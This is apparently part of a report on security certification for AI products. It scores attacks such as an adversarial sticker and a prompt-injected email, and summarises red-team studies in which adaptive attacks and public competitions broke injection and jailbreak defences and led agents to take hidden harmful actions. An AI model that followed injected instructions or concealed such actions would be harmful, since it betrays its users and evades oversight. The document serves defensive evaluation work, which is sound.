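Laboratories could disagree about whether training data are part of the implementation, or about which test results to accept from a model. ISO/IEC 26160 could settle such questions. According to ISO, it provides application notes for the relevant assurance requirements and for the handbook's work units, which are the individual steps evaluators follow. Application notes explain how to apply existing requirements, and the project's scope mentions no new assurance levels for AI, so the seven levels would presumably stay in place.

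The standard is at an early stage. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 November 2025 (stage 10.60), according to *ISO/IEC NP 26160* (2025), a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, which lists it as a planned International Standard. In March 2026 the responsible working group proposed an editor from Germany and co-editors from the United States, South Korea and China. The editors were to deliver a first working draft by 12 June, and experts had until 31 July to comment, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026).

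According to ISO's project page, ISO has registered the project (stage 20.00) and a working group has prepared a draft. The group planned to hold its next meeting online in September or October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026). The working draft still has to go through committee stages and ballots before publication, and experts can change its content at each step.

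Until then, evaluators have only the general text. According to its foreword, the main changes in the 2026 edition of Part 3 are updated terminology and the addition of a missing developer action for the formal security model (ISO, 2026). Even without AI, users had trouble applying the 2022 edition. CCUF complained in March 2026 that its members had to work through 263 pages of errata and interpretations to do so.

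### Separate criteria for AI

Germany's BSI considered a separate set of criteria before work on ISO/IEC 26160 began. *Evaluation Standards for Conformity Assessment of Trustworthy Cloud-based AI Applications* (Loevenich, May 2022) proposed the Trustworthy AI Services Evaluation Criteria (TAISEC) and a matching methodology, TAISEM. The name TAISEC recalls ITSEC, the European criteria of 1991.

Loevenich's approach starts from a complete technical system, such as a vehicle. Assessors work out which of the vehicle's risks depend on an AI component and turn them into requirements for that component. They evaluate the component with criteria that are the same for every industry, then combine the results into a judgement about the vehicle. Companies could use the same procedures for self-assessment, attestation or certification. In the planned pilot projects, the participants would have to agree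 unanimously on an evaluation procedure before anyone carried it out.

The proposal set out aims and a roadmap to 2025, and planned for the criteria to become a European or ISO standard, but it did not include the criteria. Assessing assurance levels was an optional part of the pilots, so the proposal offers no alternative scale to compare with EAL1 to EAL7. The hardest aim may be combining results into a judgement about the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents protected individually against prompt injection can become vulnerable when they work together, so the whole system would need separate tests.

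TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has used its own catalogue to audit several AI systems in production. It began developing the catalogue in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe its three pillars as secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part relies on a statistical test:

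1. The developer defines the application domain statistically, for example as the external emails that Austrian companies with 50 to 500 employees receive.
2. The parties set minimum performance requirements according to the risk, such as that the filter may miss at most 2% of harmful emails.
3. The auditors test the filter on independent samples from that domain.

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 harmful emails and the filter misses 10. The observed rate is 1%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 1.7%, so the filter passes. If it misses 15, it fails because the upper limit rises to about 2.3%, even though the observed rate is only 1.5%. The auditors do not need to know how the filter works, so it doesn't matter for this test that they can't read its weights.

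The result applies only if the sample represents the domain and the developer has not trained on it. Schweighofer and colleagues report that audits often uncovered inadequate definitions of the domain and data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training process. The filter's developer could cause leakage by accident, for instance by putting an email in the training set and a reply that quotes it in the test set. The auditors also found developers who had neglected biases or had no way to detect changes in the data over time.

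This method sets stricter performance requirements when the risk is higher, whereas a higher EAL requires a deeper examination of the product and its development. The statistical test gives a buyer a number that no EAL provides. But that number is an average over the domain, so the 2% limit does not limit how often a deliberate attack succeeds. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore treat robustness as a separate question.

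Common Criteria lets developers add extended assurance requirements to an EAL, so a security target for the mail filter could claim EAL2 together with a statistical test on independently collected emails. Under exact conformance, the protection profile itself would have to include the test.

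## Rating how hard an AI system is to attack

Common Criteria evaluators judge a product's resistance to deliberate attack, which statistical tests do not measure, by looking for attacks that work and scoring the effort each one takes. The total score for each attack is its attack potential. The product fails if any successful attack has a score within reach of the attackers the product has to resist.

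### The five steps of vulnerability analysis

The developer sets the strength of those attackers by choosing one of the five steps of vulnerability analysis, usually as part of an evaluation assurance level. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' handbook, describes what each step involves.

| Step | Part of | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attackers the product must resist |
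|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Searches public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Also studies the design documents, without a fixed plan | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | Also reads part of the implementation and follows up anything that looks doubtful | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | Works through all the design evidence by a method planned in advance | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | Uses a more advanced version of the same method | High |

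At AVA_VAN.3, an evaluator of the mail assistant might notice that the program for opening attachments is unusually complicated and look for weaknesses there without a particular attack in mind. At AVA_VAN.4, the evaluator would first write a plan, for example to examine every route by which outside text can reach the model, including attachments, calendar invitations and file names.

The steps also differ in how much published research the evaluator has to know. Under Common Criteria, evaluators at the first two steps are expected to be familiar with security mailing lists and bulletins about known flaws, but not with conference papers or university theses, which become part of the search only at AVA_VAN.3. Researchers publish many attacks on AI models as conference papers, so an evaluator working at EAL2 could do everything the method requires and still miss a well-known attack. A certification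 body can reduce this risk by giving its laboratories an up-to-date list of attacks that evaluators must take into account.

### How evaluators calculate attack potential

Evaluators score each attack on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
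| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker is familiar with how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and techniques for devising new attacks. Information is restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if only certain teams have it, and critical if only a few people do.

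The window of opportunity measures how much access to the product the attacker needs. Access is easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, and moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples. Equipment is standard if it is readily available, specialised if it takes some effort to buy or program, and bespoke if it is custom-made, very expensive or available only to a restricted group.

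The factors can partly replace one another, since an expert may need less time than a beginner. The evaluator looks for the cheapest combination and compares its total with these ranges:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Steps the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
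| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A product fails if even one successful attack has too low a score, no matter how much effort the other attacks need. For example, if the developer chose AVA_VAN.5, a successful attack worth 21 points fails the product. Evaluators also have to consider combinations of weaknesses, because one can make another easier to exploit.

According to Common Criteria, the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Whether one total can represent an attacker's effort is also debatable. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine learning in autonomous vehicles, could not reduce that effort to a single value, so it uses four, which the reader has to interpret individually. But a certification scheme needs a pass or a fail, so somebody eventually has to weigh a month of work against an expert's skill.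 A published table at least lets others check how they did it.

### Scoring a sticker and a malicious email

Suppose a supermarket checkout recognises products by camera. A thief designs a printed sticker to make the model mistake an expensive bottle of wine for a soft drink. The thief photographs the products, trains a substitute model at home, and tries out different stickers during visits to the shop over three weeks. In the second attack, a competitor of the company that uses the mail assistant spends two days writing an invoice with a hidden instruction to send back the price list. The competitor practises on a purchased copy of the assistant. The scores below are illustrative and assume that both attacks work.

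| Factor | Sticker | Points | Malicious email | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 | Two days | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert, who has to adapt a published method to this camera and lighting | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: repeated visits to the shop | 4 | Easy: a few emails | 1 |
| Equipment | Home computer and printer | 0 | Ordinary computer | 0 |
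| **Total** | | **14** | | **5** |

The sticker attack requires Moderate attack potential, so the checkout could still pass AVA_VAN.3 and, if it met the other requirements, receive a certificate at EAL4. The assistant fails at every level, including EAL1. Changing a single circumstance can alter either result.

| Attack | What changes | New total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Someone publishes a program that designs such stickers, so a proficient attacker can manage | 11 | The checkout now fails AVA_VAN.3 |
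| Sticker | The thief needs the model's weights, which only one team at the developer can access | 21 | The checkout now passes AVA_VAN.4 |
| Email | Finding an instruction that works takes two months | 11 | The assistant now passes AVA_VAN.2 |
| Email | The competitor needs the rules of the outgoing filter, which only one team knows | 12 | The assistant now passes AVA_VAN.2 |
| Email | The mail server accepts messages only from approved suppliers | None | The evaluator no longer counts this attack |

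Some of these improvements depend on conditions that may not hold. The filter's rules are worth seven points only while they stay secret, and a competitor might get the model to repeat them if the developer wrote them into the system prompt. The last row depends on an assumption about the customer's mail server, and the laboratory would have to accept that assumption. A competitor who took over a supplier's account could still reach the assistant, but that would be a separate attack with its own score.

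Evaluators could also disagree about the original scores. Common Criteria defines expertise by knowledge of algorithms, protocols and hardware, so it gives little guidance on how to rate someone who knows nothing about neural networks but is good at writing instructions that models follow. If the evaluator rates this person a layman, the email attack scores 2. This rating does not change the assistant's verdict, but a three-point disagreement about the sticker attack would determine whether the checkout passes AVA_VAN.3.

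### ISO/IEC 25959 and attacks on image recognition

ISO/IEC 25959 would give evaluators a points table for image recognition based on deep learning, which covers the checkout as well as face recognition, video surveillance and autonomous driving. The British Standards Institution's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* sets out the case for it.

The proposal's main argument is that laboratories cannot keep up with the research, because a laboratory with a few months for a low-level evaluation cannot study every paper. By the proposal's count, about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common programming error that attackers exploit in ordinary software. Another 613 titles contain "poisoning attacks" and 568 contain "deep learning privacy".

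The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Evaluators learn about buffer overflows mostly from databases of flaws in particular products, which a count of academic titles leaves out. Also, many of the 2,750 papers concern speech or other types of input. But AI evaluators have no equally complete database, so they have to look for relevant attacks in the papers.

The proposal would use attack potential to filter attacks described in papers. An evaluator could set an attack aside if it needs more effort than the product has to withstand. The existing table is hard to use this way because it has no entries specific to deep learning. Its four levels of attack potential also don't match the three assurance levels in EU law.

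The new table would therefore express the five factors in terms that researchers already use. Points for knowledge of the product could depend on whether the attacker sees only the model's answers (a black-box attack) or also has its weights and design (a white-box attack). The number of queries, meaning how many images the attacker must submit before one works, could measure the window of opportunity. GPU time, or hours of computation on graphics processors, could count towards elapsed time or equipment. The proposal also mentions how noticeable the altered image is, which matters at a checkout where staff may see the sticker. It does not yet assign points to any of these measures.

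The proposal does illustrate which attacks a laboratory should concentrate on at three levels of risk:

| Product | Attacks to examine | Attacks to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition for personal use, with little at stake | Black-box attacks that need little or no knowledge of the product | Attacks in which the attacker trains a model to create the altered image |
| Automated checkout | Physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world | Attacks that only alter the pixels of a digital image |
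| Autonomous driving | White-box attacks by someone who knows the training data, the model and its defences | None named; evaluators should adapt promising digital attacks to real cameras and lighting |

A filter like this would save a laboratory much reading, but its first row is risky. An expert may have to train a model to design a sticker, but anyone who finds the finished design online can print it. A laboratory that sets the attack aside because of the training would miss attackers who only need to print the sticker.

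According to DIN's project page, work on ISO/IEC 25959 started on 18 September 2025 and the project is at the working draft stage, so experts can still change the table before committees and national bodies vote on it. The same working group is preparing ISO/IEC 26160. The scope allows other fields to use the table, but a laboratory evaluating the mail assistant would have to work out for itself what replaces a sticker's visibility or a camera's angle.

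### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives each attack one score, which includes the work of discovering it, but smart-card evaluators score discovery and repetition separately. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) explains that people who rely on a certificate need to know both how hard an attack is to demonstrate and how hard it is to carry out "once a script is published on the Internet".

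The EU's cybersecurity agency has adopted the method for European certificates. In ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), "identification" covers creating the attack and showing that it works, and ends with step-by-step instructions. "Exploitation" covers a different attacker who follows those instructions on another card. These are some of the points from the February 2025 text:

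| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Standard equipment | 1 | 2 |
| Specialised equipment | 3 | 4 |

The evaluator adds the two scores. Because the table counts effort twice, the ranges are higher than in the general method. A card whose easiest attack scores 15 or less gets no rating. A card that scores 16 to 20 resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024, since updated) dates the version now in force to 16 December 2025. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) uses the same ranges.

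If finding an attack on a card takes three weeks, an expert and specialised equipment, but only public information and a few samples, identification scores 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 points. If attacking the next card takes several days, another expert and the same equipment, exploitation adds 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The total is 23, and the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers. If a layman can instead run a published program in a few minutes on an ordinary computer, exploitation adds only 2 and the total falls to 13. The card then gets no rating, even though the attack was just as hard to find.

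Many attacks on AI models resemble the second case. An instruction that works against one copy of the mail assistant may work against every copy, and an attacker can repeat it by copying and pasting. ENISA has a rule for a similar situation in smart cards. If the first attacker extracts a secret master key that all the cards share, evaluators generally give no points for exploitation, because the attack instructions already contain the key.

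However, adding the scores can hide how easy an attack is to repeat. Suppose several experts from different fields (7 points) need more than a month (5), sensitive information (4) and bespoke equipment (5) to find an instruction that defeats the assistant. With 21 points, the assistant would be rated as resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers, even if anyone could use the instruction afterwards. For AI products, a laboratory would do better to publish the two scores side by side, so that buyers could see that the protection lasts only until somebody shares the instruction.

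ENISA awards points for the time evaluators spend developing a new type of attack, but only for products evaluated before a date that the certification body sets. This limit would suit AI research, where a technique that takes an expert months to invent can soon become a function in a free software library.

The separate scores are not specific to chips. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, applied them to software in its *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021). The French laboratory CESTI LETI justified a special smart-card table on the grounds that the state of the art changes extremely quickly and that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. Both reasons apply equally well to AI.

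### Attacks developed on another model

An attacker who cannot get a model's weights may develop the attack on a similar model, as the thief did with the substitute at home. An image or instruction that works against one model sometimes works against another, particularly if both derive from the same original. This can lower the score for knowledge of the product. In the earlier example, the checkout reached 21 points because the thief needed secret weights. If the developer had built the checkout's model from one that anyone can download, and an attack on that public model also worked in the shop, the thief would not need the secret weights and the score would return to 14.

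Smart-card evaluators face a comparable problem with what ENISA calls sibling products, which are already on the market and share important features with the certified card but have fewer protections. They matter because laboratories often work with "open samples", special versions on which the evaluator can run test programs or bypass some countermeasures. An open sample speeds up the evaluation, but a real attacker would have to steal or otherwise obtain one.

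The evaluator calculates the score twice. One calculation estimates the effort without the open sample, and the other records what the evaluator actually did and adds points for obtaining the sample. These points range from 0 for a public sample to 9 for one that never leaves the developer. The lower total usually counts. If a sibling product on the market serves the same purpose as the sample, the points for the sample fall. For example, they fall to 2 if anyone can buy the sibling but nobody has publicly recognised that it would work as a substitute.

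The same procedure would help with AI. A developer could lend the laboratory the model's weights, or a version of the assistant with its filters switched off, and the evaluator would add points for how hard these would be for an attacker to obtain. The developer would have to disclose which public models the product derives from, since each could be a sibling. The evaluator should still try the finished attack on the certified product, because attacks do not always transfer.

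Transfer also complicates the filter in ISO/IEC 25959. A paper may describe a white-box attack because the researchers had the model's weights. If the results carry over to the checkout's model, a thief can use the same method without its weights. To decide whether to set the paper aside, the laboratory would need to know whether the attack works on other models.

### Attacks that succeed only sometimes

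The same malicious email may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, and evaluators need a way to score this. Common Criteria's own example of a chance-based attack is guessing a numerical password. Users choose four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences. In the worst case they choose four, which leaves

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities.

The system allows 60 guesses an hour. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. The evaluator has now converted the probability of a successful guess into elapsed time, for which the attack scores 1 point.

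The same calculation applies to the assistant. If one in a hundred malicious emails works, the competitor has to send 100 on average. With no limit on incoming mail, this takes minutes and the score stays at 5. If the mail server accepts only five emails a day from each unknown sender, the attack takes about 20 days, which raises elapsed time to 4 points and the window of opportunity to 4, for a total of 11. The assistant would then pass AVA_VAN.2 without any improvement to the model. But a competitor who used 20 different addresses could finish in a day, so the evaluator would have to test whether the limit can be avoided.

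For smart cards, ENISA counts samples, because an attack may destroy several chips before it succeeds. Needing more than 100 samples adds 3 points for identification and 6 for exploitation. Evaluators treat an attack as impractical if identification needs more than 2,000 samples or n / (1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower, where n is the number of products the maker expects to build. For a maker that expects to build 20,000 cards, the limit is 1,025. Software copies do not wear out, so for an AI model the number of queries is a better measure than the number of samples.

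Neither method specifies how reliable an attack must be before it counts. ENISA notes that a disturbance that works once in 10 or 100 attempts can still be useful to an attacker, depending on how people use the card. Common Criteria leaves "unlikely chance occurrences" out of the basic score but lets evaluators cite them to justify a different rating. Two laboratories could therefore reach different verdicts on an email that works once in a thousand attempts. A sensible rule would also consider what happens when an attack fails, since a failed sticker may bring a shop assistant to the checkout while a failed email may go unnoticed.

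### How AI tools lower the score

Elapsed time and expertise are both rated on the assumption that the attacker is human. AI systems can now do part of the work, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Tasks become almost six times as long in a year at the faster rate and almost three times as long at the slower one. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI considers it unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

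AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the 4.7-month figure refers to tasks that models complete with 80% reliability within a 2.5-million-token limit.

Models can now also do work that used to require training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. According to DIGIT, 2025 was the first year in which a model completed an expert-level task, one that can require up to ten years of experience.

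These results do not translate directly into points. AISI describes its set of tasks as narrow, and finding a flaw in software is different from designing a sticker or writing a malicious email. Faster work also lowers the score unevenly. Cutting an attack from a week to a day lowers it by one point, while cutting it from two months to a day lowers it by seven. If an AI tool let a layman do an expert's work, the sticker's score would drop six points, from 14 to 8, and the checkout would fail at every level, even if the thief still had to spend three weeks testing stickers in the shop.

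Common Criteria does not specify whether an AI model counts as expertise or as equipment, but it does provide that an attacker needs less skill once others have built an easy tool and distributed it freely. By that reasoning, a publicly available model is standard equipment and adds no points, and the evaluator should rate only the skill that its user still needs. Laboratories could apply this by giving the same models to staff without specialist training and recording how far they get.

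A certificate's rating therefore depends on which tools attackers had when the laboratory tested the product. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025) warns developers that a product which resists High attack potential today may later resist only Basic, because attackers refine and share their methods. With AI tools, this could happen suddenly. Suppose the email attack on the assistant works only with a powerful model that its developer has released to a few selected testers. Because access is restricted, an evaluator could rate the model as bespoke equipment, which would raise the score from 5 to 12 and let the assistant pass AVA_VAN.2. When another company releases an equally capable model to the public, the score drops back to 5, although the assistant has not changed.

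## What attack tests of language models have found

Evaluators can score only the attacks that someone has found, so developers, researchers and government institutes have recruited thousands of people and written programs to look for attacks on language models. These attackers could change their approach after every failure, and they succeeded far more often than fixed sets of test prompts had suggested.

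### Twelve defences that had passed their own tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences change the prompt's wording, others retrain the model or add a detector, and two rely on a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. The original tests of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, usually using a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program with little computing time. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

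They tested seven of the defences with the same two models on tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace also used to test FIDES and CaMeL. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. A search program generated the adaptive attacks, making up to 800 attempts per scenario and learning from each result.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attacks | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
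|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

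A laboratory that used only the fixed attacks would have recorded a perfect result for GPT-5 Mini in every row, including the one without a defence. The search program broke the model in roughly half to four-fifths of the scenarios. In the scenarios where the program succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence.

The other five defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%, and attacks on the remaining four succeeded in nearly every case.

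Some of the attack programs received the published description of the defence, and the search program had access to a detector's confidence in its decisions. This information helped but was not essential. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's steps but did not know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence. Together, the participants succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual participant in 75%. Yet in one of the contest's challenges, GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only about 0.2% of submissions worked. Someone could truthfully report this result either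 as the defence stopping about 99.8% of attacks or as attackers breaking it.

The study has limits as evidence for certification. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so the twelve results do not rank the defences. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, so they set no tight limit on computing power and did not try to measure how much effort an attack took, which Common Criteria evaluators need to know.

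### Two public competitions

The largest test so far ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, competing for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the platform, and AISI and several leading developers sponsored the test. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a set of rules, and an attempt succeeded if the agent broke a specified rule, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants saw the agent's replies immediately but not the model's name. Automated judges first decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and experts from government institutes could review appeals.

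More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and every model failed in every scenario. The organisers report a success rate of 12.7% because they divided by the number of user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Their rate was 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside data, such as a document or a log file, and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A certificate that included a success rate would have to define what counts as one attempt.

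The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke close to 100% for most models. Every attack had already worked in the competition, so the result shows how little effort an attacker needs once other people's attacks are available.

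*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week competition that covered only instructions hidden in outside data. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI and several developers helped design the scenarios, and some of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested.

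Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. They controlled one piece of text, and the agent had one turn to respond. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and wrote a final reply that did not reveal it.

Dziemian and colleagues' argument that their rates are an upper bound for attacks of this kind is only partly convincing. They point out that real attackers usually know less about the conversation, but the average includes many attempts by inexperienced participants, and a skilled attacker may do much better. The requirement to hide the action also lowers the rates, yet if the mail assistant sends a price list to a competitor, the competitor has the list even when the assistant's reply mentions sending it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts,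 but its reply met the other criteria in only about half of those cases. For the more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the harmful action occurred in 1% to 3% of attempts.

A model with a low average attack success rate can also still fail in some scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If 0.5% of independent attempts work in a scenario, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 140 attempts. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace for all the models, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

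These attacks did not always work when the organisers repeated them on the same model, though at least half did on the Claude and GPT models. An evaluator would therefore have to run a successful attack several times to learn how reliable it is. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the 13 models, all of which date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to the settings that customers use or to the models' successors.

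### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has run the longest tests of a single defence, its constitutional classifiers, which target jailbreaks. These models check requests and replies and block dangerous information, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

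*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Participants knew how the system was built. To succeed, they had to get answers to ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They could usually resubmit once, after learning which of their answers had qualified.

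None of the 113 reports met this standard in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading more than in the classifiers, so some of the partial successes may have been of little use to a criminal. One report appeared to succeed completely because a programming error let some text through after the classifier had raised an alarm. Such an error is a reason to test the complete product as well as the classifier.

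The version that went through the human test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a serious drawback. An improved version with a different constitution raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks but did not go through the same human test. Because a certificate covers one exact version, it could not combine the first version's strong result in the human test with the second version's acceptable refusal rate and computing overhead.

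In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later systems using eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks of requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
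| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers, a cheap one and a more accurate one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also uses the main model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The first row shows that a good result can quickly become outdated. The system followed the same basic design as the one that had withstood thousands of hours in the first test, but testers found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours on average. Although the third row shows zero, experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

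The final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Testers took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability discovered. Cunningham and colleagues report this as the lowest rate of the four systems, but the numbers are too small to establish an improvement over the third. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two vulnerabilities. The savings are better supported, since the extra computation fell to 3.5% of the earlier design's and the refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic. Anthropic developed all these systems and organised the tests.

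### Whether prompt injection can ever be removed

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". Databases can receive commands and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. David C expects that detectors and special training can still make attacks harder.

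He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore limit the damage with ordinary code. When a model reads an email from a stranger, for example, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that task.

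The adaptive attacks on the twelve defences support the argument. The lack of a built-in boundary explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an injected instruction, but it does not show how often injections must succeed. Success rates in the same competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, which suggests that training makes a considerable difference.

A stronger reply is that an injection does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. In designs such as CaMeL, the assistant fixes its plan before any model reads the outside text. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their automated attacks because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The designs apply a remedy similar to the one for SQL injection to the whole assistant instead of the model, but they suit only tasks that the assistant can plan in advance.

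David C recommends the same designs, so the two sides disagree more about whether those designs solve the problem than about the engineering. The reply is more useful to an evaluator, because a product can meet its declared requirements even if its model is easy to trick.

### Three possible verdicts

In ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a security test is a pass if it reveals no vulnerability and a fail if it does. Under Common Criteria, one successful attack is enough for a fail if the stated attacker could carry it out. The tests of language models instead measure how often attacks succeed, such as in 0.5% of 12,000 attempts, and there is no agreed way to turn that rate into a pass or fail.

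If developers declare that the model itself resists injection or jailbreaks, a literal reading of the certification criteria would fail all the models in both competitions, unless the successful attacks needed more effort than the certificate covers. This would treat AI like other products, and no buyer would mistake a low attack success rate for security. But a model that fails on 0.5% of attempts would receive the same verdict as one that fails on 8.5%. Developers would probably respond by leaving the model's resistance out of the security target, and buyers would learn nothing about it.

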